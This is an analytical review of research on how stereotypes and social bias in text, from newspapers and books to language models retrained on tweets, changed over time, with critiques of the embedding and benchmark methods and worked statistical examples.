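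All three measures of evaluation improved for *gay* and for all LGBTQ terms taken together, and the terms moved away from disgust and vermin. For *homosexual*, the valence of the closest words and writers' apparent approval both fell slightly. The word did not move away from vermin, and after 2000 it moved closer to disgust. In 2015 its nearest neighbours included *pedophilia*, *adultery* and *abhorrent*, whereas those of *gay* included *couples*, *marriage* and *equality*. Over the whole period, *homosexual* improved only in the average valence of the paragraphs containing it, and that improvement seems to have stopped after 2000.

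#### Why the two words diverged

The main reason is probably that writers stopped using the words interchangeably. The *Times* used *homosexual* almost exclusively until the late 1980s, and began to use *gay* outside quotations in 1987. By 2013 its rules limited *homosexual* to sexual activity, clinical contexts, and quotations and paraphrases. In 2014, 208 paragraphs contained *homosexual* and 3,669 contained *gay*. By then, neutral reporting used *gay*, and much of the remaining use of *homosexual* was in medicine, religious doctrine and the speech of opponents.

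Such a change can create two trends even if the coverage stays the same. Suppose 100 paragraphs contain *homosexual*, of which 60 are neutral with a valence of 0.55 and 40 are hostile with a valence of 0.40, for an average of 0.49. Later, 50 of the neutral paragraphs switch to *gay*. The average for *homosexual* drops to 0.43 and the average for *gay* is 0.55, but the average for all 100 is still 0.49. A researcher who followed only *homosexual* would report growing hostility, and one who compared it with *gay* would report a widening gap in attitudes.

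It is therefore safer to combine all of a group's names when measuring whether coverage of it improved, as Mendelsohn and colleagues also did. The improvement in the *Times* remains when the names are combined. It also agrees with Gallup's polls, in which the share of Americans who thought gay or lesbian relations should be legal rose from 32% in 1986 to 73% in 2019. But Gallup asked about "homosexual relations" until 2008 and then switched to "gay and lesbian relations", and a change of wording alone can affect a poll's results. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues that the paper describes, respondents supported "homosexual rights" less than "gay and lesbian rights".

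#### Agency and the views of people in the news

Agency was the exception to the general improvement. It fell for all the LGBTQ labels when measured by verbs, though it also fell for *American*, a comparison term. It rose for *gay* and for the combined terms when measured by how powerful the neighbouring words are, but this second measure may not capture agency at all. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked online workers to read the paragraphs that scored highest and lowest on each embedding measure, and the workers saw the expected difference for evaluation, disgust and vermin, but not for agency.

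The researchers sorted these paragraphs by whose attitude was most prominent and asked the workers to rate that attitude. The difference between the best and worst paragraphs was largest for people whom the article described, smaller for people it quoted, and smallest for the author. Much of the hostility in the scores therefore came from people the newspaper described or quoted. *Gay* was close to unusually negative words in 1999, after the murder of the gay student Matthew Shepard, and again in 2014, when the paper covered anti-gay laws in Uganda and Russia. Topics can also raise the scores. *Marriage* is a very positive word, so a paragraph stating that only two candidates clearly supported gay marriage received one of the higher valence scores. Some of the improvement after 2000 may come from the long debate over gay marriage.

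## Social groups in English-language books since 1800

The studies of gender and ethnicity mostly tested associations that researchers had chosen in advance, such as the one between women and family. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, instead compared each group with hundreds of traits to identify the most distinctive ones. They found that these changed a good deal from decade to decade, but for most groups the traits stayed about as positive or negative as before. Two later studies, one of 72 groups and one of 58 stigmatized groups, reached similar conclusions.

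There is good evidence that the traits changed gradually, but weaker evidence that valence stayed the same, mainly because the method ranks the traits that distinguish a group without measuring how strongly they distinguish it.

### How the traits are found

Charlesworth and colleagues used the HistWords embeddings of English Google Books, one for each of the 20 decades from the 1800s to the 1990s. They studied 14 groups: white, Black, Asian, Irish, Hispanic and Native American people; men and women; and old, young, fat, thin, rich and poor people. They represented each group with a list of labels, such as *Europeans* and *Caucasians* for white people, because a single label such as *Black*, which is also a colour, can mislead.

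The basic score is the mean average cosine similarity, or MAC. It is the average cosine between a trait *w* and all the labels *g* in a group's list *G*:

$$\text{MAC}(w,G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos(w,g)$$

To find what is distinctive about a group, the researchers subtract the MAC of a comparison group:

$$\text{relative score}(w)=\text{MAC}(w,A)-\text{MAC}(w,B)$$

For example, *able* has a cosine of 0.04 with men and −0.02 with women, so its relative score for men is 0.06. *Kind* has a cosine of 0.01 with both, so its relative score is zero. The researchers rank all the traits by this score in each decade and keep the top 10 (or 50). They then average the valence of those traits, as rated by people today on a scale from −4 to 4.

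They did this with a list of about 600 traits and another of about 14,000 words of all kinds. Some words were missing from the embeddings, which left 400 traits and 12,236 words for the comparisons across all decades.

Over the whole period, the traits associated with poor people (an average of −1.85) and Black people (−1.18) were the most negative, and those associated with fat people (2.06) and men (1.75) were the most positive. The negative traits associated with Black, Hispanic and Irish people mostly concerned bad character, such as *cruel* and *deceitful*. Those associated with poor people mostly concerned a lack of competence, such as *helpless* and *weak*.

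### How much the traits changed

The table gives the top ten traits of two groups in three of the decades.

| Decade | Black people, compared with white people | Fat people, compared with thin people |
|---|---|---|
| 1800s | lonely, helpless, lifeless, rebellious, deceitful, tranquil, forgiving, cruel, charitable, peaceful | loyal, forgiving, brave, merry, obedient, angry, rebellious, cheerful, friendly, spirited |
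| 1900s | untidy, foolhardy, egotistical, listless, wasteful, spiteful, lonely, deceitful, despondent, lifeless | jolly, generous, stingy, moderate, merry, enthusiastic, sophisticated, rash, stable, loyal |
| 1990s | suave, grouchy, greedy, egotistical, lustful, earthy, playful, inconsiderate, opinionated, indecisive | antisocial, dependent, inept, immature, excitable, cultured, wholesome, depressed, patient, sensitive |

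None of the traits listed for Black people in the 1800s was still listed in the 1990s, but most were unfavourable in both decades. For fat people, both the traits and their tone changed. Fatness once suggested prosperity and good cheer, but by the mid-twentieth century it had become linked to illness and lack of control.

Charlesworth and colleagues think that one of these words, *patient*, probably refers to someone under treatment for obesity rather than to a character trait, and that another, *cultured*, may well come from laboratory work on fat cells. The growing share of scientific books in Google Books could therefore explain part of the change. As a check, the researchers repeated their analyses in COHA, where the mix of genres stays steady, and found similar results.

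#### Lists of ten exaggerate change

On average, 34% of a group's top 10 traits and 48% of its top 50 were also on the list for the next decade. For the longer list of words, the figures were 26% and 27%. The lists show real continuity, since only 2.5% of the top 10 would match on average if 10 traits were drawn at random from 400 each decade. Still, about two thirds of the top 10 traits changed every ten years, which seems rapid.

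Much of that turnover comes from cutting the list at ten, since a trait that slips from tenth to eleventh drops out even if its score barely changes. If the scores of 400 traits roughly follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7 between two decades, about 33% of the top 10 and 50% of the top 50 will be the same in both, which is very close to the reported figures. The turnover is therefore consistent with scores that mostly kept their order, and noise in the embeddings accounts for some of the movement.

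Besides using the short lists, Charlesworth and colleagues correlated the MAC scores of all available traits between every pair of decades. The table shows how closely the scores from the 1800s matched those from later decades.

| Group | 1810s | 1850s | 1900s | 1950s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 groups | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Women | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
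| Black people | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Native Americans | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The 0.82 figure for a ten-year gap comes only from the first two decades, which had the least text. The highest correlation between any two decades ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the group.

The correlations fall steadily as the gap between decades grows. If the associations had stayed the same and the measurement noise in each decade were independent, a gap of 50 years would give about the same correlation as a gap of ten. The noise isn't quite independent, because the HistWords word2vec training starts each decade from the previous one's vectors. But the decline is large enough that some gradual change in content is very likely.

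The correlation of 0.52 over the full span is harder to interpret, because these scores leave out the comparison group. Within a single decade, the scores of two contrasted groups had an average correlation of 0.65. A group's scores in the 1800s were therefore less similar, on average, to its own scores in the 1990s than to the contrasted group's scores in the same decade. Some traits are closer than others to any word for people, and this shared pattern could account for much of the 0.52 even if nothing specific to a group had lasted.

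The racial and national groups changed more than the others. Charlesworth and colleagues connect this to a theory that racial categories can change because societies invent them, whereas every society uses age and gender to organise itself. Another possible explanation is that the labels for some ethnic groups were rare in early books, which makes their scores noisier.

### Did valence stay the same?

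For nine of the 14 groups, the valence of the top ten traits had no significant slope over the two centuries. It fell by 0.06 to 0.11 points a decade for fat, Native American, Asian and young people, and rose by 0.05 for poor people. Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that the content of stereotypes changes while their valence mostly persists. Poor people are an exception, because their top trait was *helpless* in every decade while the valence of their top ten traits improved.

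A non-significant slope isn't the same as a flat one, and each group has only 20 data points. For 20 evenly spaced decades, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE}(b)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{665}}$$

where *s* is how much the scores scatter around the line. Suppose *s* is 0.6 points, a plausible amount for an average of ten traits. The standard error is then 0.023, and a slope has to exceed about 0.05 a decade to be significant. That adds up to 0.93 points between the 1800s and the 1990s. The traits of Black and white people differed by 1.83 points over the whole period (−1.18 against 0.65), so the valence for Black people could have risen by half of that difference without the test detecting it.

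A straight line also cannot show a fall followed by a recovery. Four of the ten traits for Black people in the 1800s are favourable (*tranquil*, *forgiving*, *charitable* and *peaceful*). None is favourable in the 1900s, but in the 1990s *playful* is, and perhaps *suave*. A line fitted to such a series can be nearly flat even though the valence changed twice.

The slopes would be easier to interpret with a baseline for how steep they tend to be when nothing meaningful is changing. In their work on gender, Jones and colleagues created one by making 1,000 pairs of "concepts" from random words and measuring their slopes in the same HistWords embeddings. Drawing ten random traits for each decade could provide a similar baseline for valence.

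#### Modern ratings

Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that present-day raters may judge words like *meek* or *pompous* differently from a reader in 1820, but argue that ratings of traits are usually stable. In the Princeton surveys, the favourability ratings of different generations correlated at 0.88. This supports using modern ratings for the twentieth century, but the surveys cover only about 70 of the study's 200 years. The two later studies replaced the modern ratings with scores from each decade's own text and still found little overall change in valence, so the modern ratings are probably not the main reason for the result.

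#### A top ten always exists

Ranking the traits is a bigger problem, because it discards the size of their scores. Suppose the relative score of *lazy* for some group drops from 0.06 to 0.01, and the scores of all the other traits shrink in proportion. Writers would now describe the group almost exactly as they describe its comparison group. But the traits would keep the same order, so the top ten and its valence would not change. The method would show perfect stability even though the bias had fallen by five sixths.

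There is some evidence that differences between groups did shrink. Charlesworth and colleagues correlated the trait scores of contrasted groups in each decade, and most pairs became more alike. The correlation between Black and white people was 0.60 in the 1800s, 0.42 in the 1900s and 0.73 in the 1990s. Between men and women, it rose from 0.74 in the 1800s to 0.94 in the 1990s. If the scores of both groups are equally spread out, the typical difference between them is proportional to

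$$\sqrt{1-r}$$

so the change from 0.42 to 0.73 means that the typical difference between Black and white people became about a third smaller during the twentieth century. For men and women, the difference roughly halved over the two centuries.

These estimates are rough. Noise lowers correlations, and larger collections of text reduce noise, so groups would look more alike in later decades even if writers hadn't changed how they described them. The increase was also less consistent in COHA. But noise doesn't easily explain why descriptions of Black and white people were more alike in the 1800s than in the 1900s, when there was more text. The results are compatible with descriptions of Black people becoming more similar to those of white people over time, but staying negative where they differed.

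### Why the Princeton surveys look different

Princeton students described Black Americans with much more favourable traits in 2000–2007 than in 1932, but the valence of the traits linked to them in books showed no significant trend. Charlesworth and colleagues think the main reason is that students know they are answering a question about prejudice and avoid negative traits. A novelist isn't answering such a question, so books may contain negativity that people would leave out of a survey.

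The explanation is plausible, since some Princeton students changed their answers after thinking about how others saw them. Another possible explanation is that the surveys cover 75 years, while the slopes in books cover 200. Charlesworth and colleagues mention that such a long span may smooth out changes that lasted a few decades. A fairer comparison would use a slope fitted only to books from the 1930s through the 1990s.

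Books also lag behind opinion. A manuscript can take years to be published, old books get reprinted, and a history published in 1980 may describe how people thought in 1800. Charlesworth and colleagues note that their results could therefore underestimate how much attitudes changed. The embeddings also stop in 1999, so they don't cover the years of the last Princeton survey.

A more recent study of people produced results closer to those from books. *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes* (2025) measured both participants' knowledge of stereotypes about Black people and their personal beliefs. The traits had changed, and participants with egalitarian values chose more varied ones, but the stereotypes were, if anything, more negative than in earlier research. Direct questions can therefore also reveal lasting negativity, so the contrast between surveys and books may depend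 partly on whether researchers ask about stereotypes or personal beliefs.

### 72 groups in four bodies of text

Charlesworth, Sanjeev and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Predicting Stereotype Change in Large Language Corpora*, extended the method to 72 groups between 1900 and 2015. They matched each of 36 stigmatized groups with a contrast group, such as unemployed with employed people. Their four sources were Google Books, COHA, the *New York Times* and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Only the first two cover most of the twentieth century. The newspaper articles start in 1990, and the web pages are undated and so can't be used to measure change.

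The researchers distinguish a stereotype's "manifest" content, meaning the traits themselves, from its "latent" content, meaning how positive, warm or competent those traits are on average. In Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023), Charlesworth gives the example of Black Americans, whom writers associated with *lazy* in the 1900s and *helpless* in the 1990s. Both words imply incompetence. Overall, the researchers found that manifest content changed by a moderate to large amount, while latent content was more stable.

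#### Two improvements to the method

Counting how many traits stay on a list treats a change from *kind* to *friendly* like a change from *kind* to *angry*. The study's supplement, *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, describes a measure that takes similar meanings into account. It averages the cosines between all pairs of traits from two successive decades, and subtracts the result from 1:

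$$\text{change}=1-\operatorname{mean}_{a\in W_t,\;b\in W_{t+1}}\cos(a,b)$$

*W<sub>t</sub>* is the group's top ten in decade *t*.

This measure gives a score above zero even when a list hasn't changed. Suppose that a list stays the same and that two different traits on it have an average cosine of 0.25. Of the 100 pairs, 10 match a trait with itself and have a cosine of 1, and the other 90 average 0.25. The overall average is 0.325, so the unchanged list gets a change score of 0.675. The scores of the 72 groups ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. The researchers regard anything above 0.5 as strong, but without a baseline, these scores don't show that the surface content changed much. However, the researchers add that counting the shared traits instead led to the same main conclusions.

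The second improvement deals with modern ratings. For each decade, the researchers scored every trait by how much closer it was to four good words (*good*, *pleasant*, *excellent* and *wonderful*) than to four bad ones (*bad*, *unpleasant*, *horrible* and *nasty*). All eight words had kept their meaning. A trait that used to be a compliment can therefore count as positive in the decades when people used it that way.

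They also tried comparing each group's labels directly with good and bad words, without using the traits. Across the groups, the trends from the two methods correlated at only 0.46, so which groups seem to have improved depends a good deal on the measure of valence.

#### An average of opposite trends

The researchers summarised the direction of change by calculating Spearman's correlation between each group's valence and the date, then averaging the correlations. A positive correlation means the group's traits became more favourable.

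| Source | Average correlation with time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books | −0.17 | −0.30 to −0.04 |
| COHA | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.26 |
| *New York Times* | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| All three | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.09 |

The overall average is close to zero partly because valence fell in Google Books and rose in COHA, the two longest sources. Both trends were statistically significant. COHA is much smaller, but it is probably the better guide to the direction of change because scientific writing takes up a growing share of Google Books. Groups that improved more in one source tended somewhat to improve more in the other, with a correlation of 0.38.

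The average also combines stigmatized groups with their contrast groups, so it can't show whether the bias between them changed. If the traits associated with poor people become more favourable and those associated with rich people less so, the average can stay the same while the gap narrows. In 30 of the 36 pairs, the two groups' results moved in opposite directions. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers choose each group's traits by contrast with the other's.

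The stigmatized group had the more favourable trend in 27 of 35 pairs. This count excludes the pair of Christians and other religious groups, where it is unclear which side is stigmatized. The trend was more favourable for Muslims (0.48) than for Christians (−0.31), for example, and for immigrants (0.39) than for citizens (−0.12). The eight exceptions included servers compared with managers, and gay people compared with heterosexuals. The trends are often weak, and many pairs share a contrast group, such as white people. But they suggest that the gap in valence narrowed more often than it widened, which the near-zero average does not show.

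#### Which groups changed most

According to Kellogg Insight, the surface content changed considerably more for sociodemographic groups, such as racial and age groups, than for groups defined by the body, such as fat or disabled people. When the researchers analysed each source separately, the difference had the same direction in all three, but it was significant in the *New York Times* (*p* = 0.01) and not in COHA (*p* = 0.32) or Google Books (*p* = 0.48). The finding may therefore describe journalism since 1990 better than the whole century.

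Charlesworth suggests that stereotypes change more easily when sources disagree about a group. On this account, everyone wrote about fat and disabled people in the same negative way, so the stereotypes went uncontested. The supplement gives little support for this idea. The researchers tested whether disagreement between Google Books and COHA in one decade predicted change in the next, or whether change in one decade predicted disagreement in the next. They found a link in at least one direction for 6 of the 72 groups in Google Books and 9 in COHA. With two tests per group, about 7 groups in each would show a link by chance.

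The most consistent result, found in all three dated sources, is that groups mentioned more often changed more in surface content. Noise alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since it affects rare words most. Charlesworth takes the result as a reason for hope, because activists can bring a group to people's attention. But the result is only a correlation, and groups may also attract more attention because views of them are changing.

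### 58 stigmatized groups

In *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler ask whether society's overall level of negativity changed between 1900 and 2000. From a list of 93 stigmatized identities, they kept the 58 that single words could represent, including blind people, smokers, Muslims, and servers. As before, they took each group's top ten traits in each decade and averaged the traits' valence in that decade's text. Unlike the two earlier studies, this one has no comparison groups, so the top traits are those closest to the group's labels.

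They then fitted all the groups together with a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall trend and lets each group depart from it:

$$V_{gt}=(a+a_g)+(b+b_g)\,t+e_{gt}$$

*V<sub>gt</sub>* is the valence of group *g* in decade *t*. The overall slope is *b*, and a single group's slope is *b* + *b<sub>g</sub>*.

The overall slope was −0.0030, with a 95% probability under the model that the true value lies between −0.0042 and −0.0017 (the 95% credible interval). This range excludes zero, so the analysis detected a small move towards more negative traits. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler nevertheless call the level of negativity "remarkably stable" because the slope is so small.

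#### When is a slope negligible?

To support that judgement, they set a "region of practical equivalence", a range of slopes too small to matter. By convention, they used

$$-0.1\,\text{SD}<b<0.1\,\text{SD}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the valence scores. All of the model's estimates of the overall slope fell inside the range. This is better than reporting that a slope is non-significant, because a noisy study can't pass the test just by being noisy.

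The strictness of the test depends on the unit of time. The sizes of the scores suggest that the slope is a change per decade. If so, a slope of 0.1 standard deviations per decade counts as negligible, even though it adds up to a whole standard deviation in a century. The estimated slope adds up to a fall of 0.03. For all the estimates to fit inside the range, the standard deviation must be at least 0.042, so the fall could be as large as 0.7 standard deviations. Psychologists would not usually call an effect of that size negligible. As a robustness check, the researchers also tried a range half as wide.

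The overall result held in several other checks, including a repeat of the analysis in COHA, shorter lists of labels, and controls for the labels' frequency, multiple meanings and changes in meaning where those data were available. The trend is therefore small, but whether it is negligible is less certain.

#### Reproducibility

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler propose two mechanisms that could keep negativity steady. The first, "reproducibility", is that society keeps producing negative views of the same group, by new means if necessary. In the United States, for example, slavery gave way to segregation laws and later to subtler forms of racism. The idea comes from a theory that as long as people have a motive to stigmatize a group, such as a wish to dominate it, they will replace any form of stigma that stops working.

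The researchers assigned a group to this mechanism if the 95% interval for the group's own slope included zero. Thirty-three groups met this criterion, and the researchers divided them into three patterns.

| Pattern | Groups | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep stability | 13 | Similar traits, with the same valence and meaning | *Silent*, *listless* and *dull* for mute people in both 1900 and 2000 |
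| Valence and semantic stability | 10 | New traits, with similar valence, warmth and competence | *Reckless* and *coarse*, then *sloppy* and *thoughtless*, for Black people |
| Valence stability | 10 | Similar valence, but a change in warmth or competence | *Harsh* and *cruel*, then *inept* and *immature*, for criminals |

The second and third patterns best illustrate changing content with steady valence. But a group classified as stable can have nearly the same slope as one classified as changing. The slope for schizophrenic people was −0.0030, with an interval from −0.0064 to 0.0004, which includes zero, so they count as stable. The slope for people with psoriasis was −0.0039, with an interval from −0.0075 to −0.0005, so they count as changing. The two slopes differ by much less than the uncertainty in either. By the same rule, the overall slope would count as a change too.

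A flat slope is also consistent with several explanations. People may have kept finding new ways to stigmatize a group, books may have repeated old descriptions, or the measure may not be very sensitive. Dallimore and colleagues investigated whether people's memory for information that fits a stereotype helps explain why the content of stereotypes survives social change.

#### Replacement

The second proposed mechanism is "replacement", in which negativity moves from one group to another, so that the total stays about the same. In Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler's example, hostility towards Black Americans grew in the North as they moved there between 1915 and 1930, while hostility towards European immigrants in the same areas declined.

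The researchers assigned the other 25 groups to replacement because their slopes differed from zero. They reason that negativity can't be transferred to or from a group whose valence doesn't change. That makes change necessary for replacement but not sufficient, because a group's valence can change for many reasons unrelated to any other group. The rule counts all of these changes as replacement.

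The slopes don't look like a transfer of negativity from some groups to others. All 25 changing groups became more negative, and none of the 58 became detectably more positive. Seventeen groups had slopes slightly above zero, all within the margin of error. These positive slopes add up to 0.019 and the negative slopes to −0.193, so gains for some groups offset only about a tenth of the losses for others. If negativity was transferred to the 25 groups, it must have come from groups outside the study.

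The researchers also tested for three kinds of replacement, and the results are weak:

- **Transfer between groups with similar meanings:** only asexual people fit this pattern. Their traits became more negative while those of infertile people and atheists, who are close to them in warmth and competence, became slightly more positive. But neither of those improvements was distinguishable from zero.
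- **Transfer by other routes:** this category holds 19 groups, for which similarity in meaning didn't predict the pattern of change. The researchers suggest that geography or a group's relative size may matter instead, but they didn't test either. The category contains whatever the other two couldn't explain.
- **Generalization:** five groups, including smokers and immigrants, became more negative along with similar groups. As the researchers point out, this would change the overall level of negativity, so it can't help to explain why that level stayed the same.

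#### Other reasons why 25 groups became more negative

The sample may be part of the reason, because the 58 groups come from a list of identities that are stigmatized today. A group that was despised in 1900 and has since been accepted is unlikely to be on such a list. Irish people, who were among the 14 groups in the 200-year study, are missing, and so are the other European immigrant groups in the researchers' example of replacement. Such a sample tends to miss declines in stigma and include increases, and it leaves out the groups that would have passed their stigma on to others.

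Another reason may be a general drift in the books themselves. In the study of 72 groups, average valence in Google Books fell for both stigmatized and contrast groups. Such a drift would make many of the 58 groups look worse, and the researchers can't subtract it without comparison groups.

The trait lists show signs of such a drift. In 1900, neither *bossy* nor *suave* was among the top ten traits of any group. In 2000, *bossy* was on the lists of 20 groups and *suave* on the lists of 16, including blind, homeless and uneducated people, gang members and servers. *Spiteful* went from 7 lists to 25. It seems unlikely that writers came to see all these people as suave. Embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, so uncommon adjectives may have ended up close to uncommon group names regardless of how writers described the groups. The controls for word frequency covered the group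 labels but not the traits. Since many of these adjectives are unfavourable, the effect could lower the valence of many groups at once.

A few of the steepest slopes probably come from labels that changed meaning. People with HIV had the largest fall, with a slope of −0.0132. HIV was unknown in 1900, and the group's top traits for that year include *spiritual*, *ethical* and *artistic*, perhaps because a label such as *aids* still meant forms of help. *Gay*, which had *jolly* among its traits in 1900, also fell steeply.

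The data therefore don't show replacement. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler describe their tests as initial, and have since developed the framework further in *The Stigma Stability Framework* (2025). A stronger test would include groups that lost their stigma during the century and measure every group against a comparison group. To support replacement, the results would have to show that one group's valence fell soon after a related group's rose, and that this happened more often than in randomly matched pairs.

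## Language models retrained every three months on Twitter posts, 2020 to 2022

*Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) examines whether bias in language models changes within a few years, a shorter period than the decades compared in the studies of books. The researchers tested 11 versions of one model, each trained on three more months of Twitter posts than the version before. Between March 2020 and September 2022, the overall bias score hardly changed, but the scores for some kinds of bias, such as bias about religion, changed a good deal.

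This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because each model inherits most of its associations from the one before. Also, on one of the two benchmarks, the overall score varied as little across models covering 190 years of text as it did across these.

### How each model continues from the last

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) built a series of models of the same name. They started from RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, and trained it further on 90 million tweets from before 2020. Every three months, they trained their latest model on newer tweets, using 4.2 million at a time in 2020 and 2021. The June 2020 model is therefore the March 2020 model with a little more training.

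To sample everyday conversation, the researchers collected English tweets containing any of ten very common words, at five-minute intervals throughout each quarter. They left out retweets, advertisements, near-duplicates, and posts with links or pictures. They also excluded the most active 1% of users, many of whom are probably bots.

The models' predictions changed quickly with the news. Loureiro and colleagues had each model fill in the missing word in a sentence about forgetting to bring something. The top prediction was *bag* for the early 2020 model, *mask* for the next two models, and *bag* again by the end of the year.

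### The AULA score

Zhou and colleagues tested the models on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A CrowS-Pairs item applies the same description to different groups, as with the female and male astrophysicists. In a StereoSet item, only the description changes, so a mother is either *overbearing* or *accomplished*.

They scored the sentences with a method from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, called All Unmasked Likelihood with Attention weights, or AULA. It works as follows:

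1. The model receives the whole sentence, with no word hidden.
2. For each position, it gives the probability of the word that is actually there. This isn't always close to 1, because the model works from a compressed version of the sentence. BERT recovers only 83% of the words in CrowS-Pairs this way.
3. The researcher takes the logarithm of each probability and multiplies it by the word's attention weight, a measure of how much the model relies on that word in processing the sentence.
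4. The average of these products is the sentence's score.

In symbols,

$$\text{AULA}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\alpha_i\log P(w_i\mid S)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is a word (or part of one), *α<sub>i</sub>* is its attention weight and |*S*| is the length of the sentence. The bias score is again the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher.

Kaneko and Bollegala give an example of two sentences, one saying that immigrants are good only at jobs without much human contact and the other saying the same of Americans. BERT's AULA score is higher for the sentence about immigrants (−0.01) than for the one about Americans (−0.03), so the pair counts as stereotyped. The original CrowS-Pairs scoring, which hides one word at a time, gives the opposite result. Kaneko and Bollegala argue that hiding words removes information the model needs and lets common words distort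 the score. AULA also matched people's judgements of which pairs were biased more closely.

The choice of scoring method can change a bias score more than two years of retraining on tweets. BERT's score for socioeconomic status is 58.7 with the original method and 45.4 with AULA. Both methods ignore the size of a preference, so a pair decided by 0.01 counts as much as one decided by a wide margin. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* criticises scores of this type as unreliable when a dataset is small.

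### A steady total and moving parts

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each score across the 11 models.

| Category | CrowS-Pairs: pairs | Mean | SD | StereoSet: pairs | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1,508 | 45.88 | 1.41 | 2,106 | 57.23 | 1.09 |
| Race | 516 | 38.53 | 5.77 | 962 | 56.28 | 1.02 |
| Gender | 262 | 48.61 | 2.23 | 255 | 58.00 | 2.47 |
| Religion | 105 | 42.86 | 5.30 | 79 | 56.04 | 4.81 |
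| Profession | – | – | – | 810 | 58.24 | 2.15 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 48.84 | 4.79 | – | – | – |
| Nationality | 159 | 42.37 | 1.91 | – | – | – |
| Age | 87 | 56.42 | 2.93 | – | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 62.55 | 5.36 | – | – | – |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 53.25 | 4.62 | – | – | – |
| Disability | 60 | 66.67 | 4.08 | – | – | – |

The largest change that Zhou and colleagues single out is in the StereoSet religion score, which rose from 51 to 63, with a dip below 50 in June 2020. The score is based on 79 pairs, so the rise is a net change of about ten pairs. If only ten pairs switched, all towards the stereotype, the change would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.002). But if 20 switched towards it and ten away, the same net change could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

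The 12-point rise in the religion score adds only about 0.45 points to the overall score, because religion accounts for just 79 pairs, under 4% of StereoSet.

A total can also stay the same because large categories move in opposite directions. The following example uses invented numbers with the real sizes of the CrowS-Pairs categories.

| Category | Pairs | Stereotyped choices, first model | Stereotyped choices, later model |
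|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 206 (39.9%) | 175 (33.9%) |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 80 (46.5%) | 96 (55.8%) |
| Nationality | 159 | 65 (40.9%) | 80 (50.3%) |
| The other six | 661 | 341 (51.6%) | 341 (51.6%) |
| Overall | 1,508 | 692 (45.9%) | 692 (45.9%) |

Race falls by six points and two other categories rise by over nine, yet the overall score is identical.

Some cancellation took place in the real data. If all the StereoSet categories had risen and fallen in step, the standard deviation of the total would have been the weighted sum of theirs,

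$$\text{SD}_{\text{overall}}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\text{SD}_k=1.77$$

where *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of pairs in category *k* and *N* is the number in the whole benchmark. The actual figure was 1.09. Gender, profession and religion did tend to move together, but race, with almost half the pairs, tended to move the other way.

For CrowS-Pairs, the same calculation gives 4.30, against an actual 1.41, which suggests much heavier cancellation. Race and sexual orientation, for example, had a correlation of −0.81. However, the published CrowS-Pairs figures are inconsistent. The category means, weighted by the number of pairs, give an overall mean of 46.27, but the reported mean is 45.88. The equivalent StereoSet figures match exactly. Either a race score about 12 points too high or an overall score about four points too low, at a single date, would explain the gap. Race scored above 50 only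 once, in December 2021, so it may rank as the most changeable category only because of one doubtful number.

These movements are also hard to read as changes over time because a standard deviation ignores the order of the dates, so a steady climb and random jumping can produce the same value. Zhou and colleagues computed standard errors by resampling the 11 scores, which doesn't show how much a score would vary if the same model were retrained on the same tweets. They acknowledge that they didn't test this, because training is expensive. Some of the movement in the small categories could therefore be training noise.

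### Did the models follow the tweets?

Zhou and colleagues also measured the tone of tweets that mention particular groups. They collected the tweets themselves using the TimeLMs procedure, gathering between 7.8 and 9.5 million a quarter in 2020 and 2021 and over 18 million a quarter in 2022. These tweets should be similar to the ones that trained the models, though not exactly the same.

A program labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The negativity score for a group is

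$$100\times\frac{\text{negative tweets}}{\text{positive tweets}+\text{negative tweets}}$$

The researchers used the 50 most popular female and male baby names in the United States for gender, and 20 names typical of Black Americans and 20 typical of white Americans for race. For religion and age, they used terms such as *jewish*, *Christians*, *teenage* and *elderly*.

Tweets with female names scored between 58 and 64 throughout, and tweets with male names between 30 and 33. A check within the same study contradicts this gap. The researchers drew five random samples, each a fifth of the tweets from early 2020, and the male score was about 60 in every sample, compared with 30 for the full set. Random samples that large can't all differ so much from the whole, so one of the figures must be wrong. If 60 is correct, the scores for men and women were nearly equal.

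Chance had little effect on the female score, which varied by only 0.16 points (one standard deviation) between samples but by 2.03 between quarters. The score fell from 62 in March 2020 to 58 in June 2021, then rose to 64 by September 2022, so tweets with female names became somewhat less negative and then more negative again.

The models' bias followed these changes only loosely. Negativity towards both Black and white names fell between June 2020 and June 2021 and rose from December 2021. The models' race score on CrowS-Pairs stayed level until March 2021 and peaked in December 2021, when negativity began to rise. The match was closer for age, as negativity towards old people and the models' age bias both rose between December 2021 and March 2022, but one shared rise could be a coincidence.

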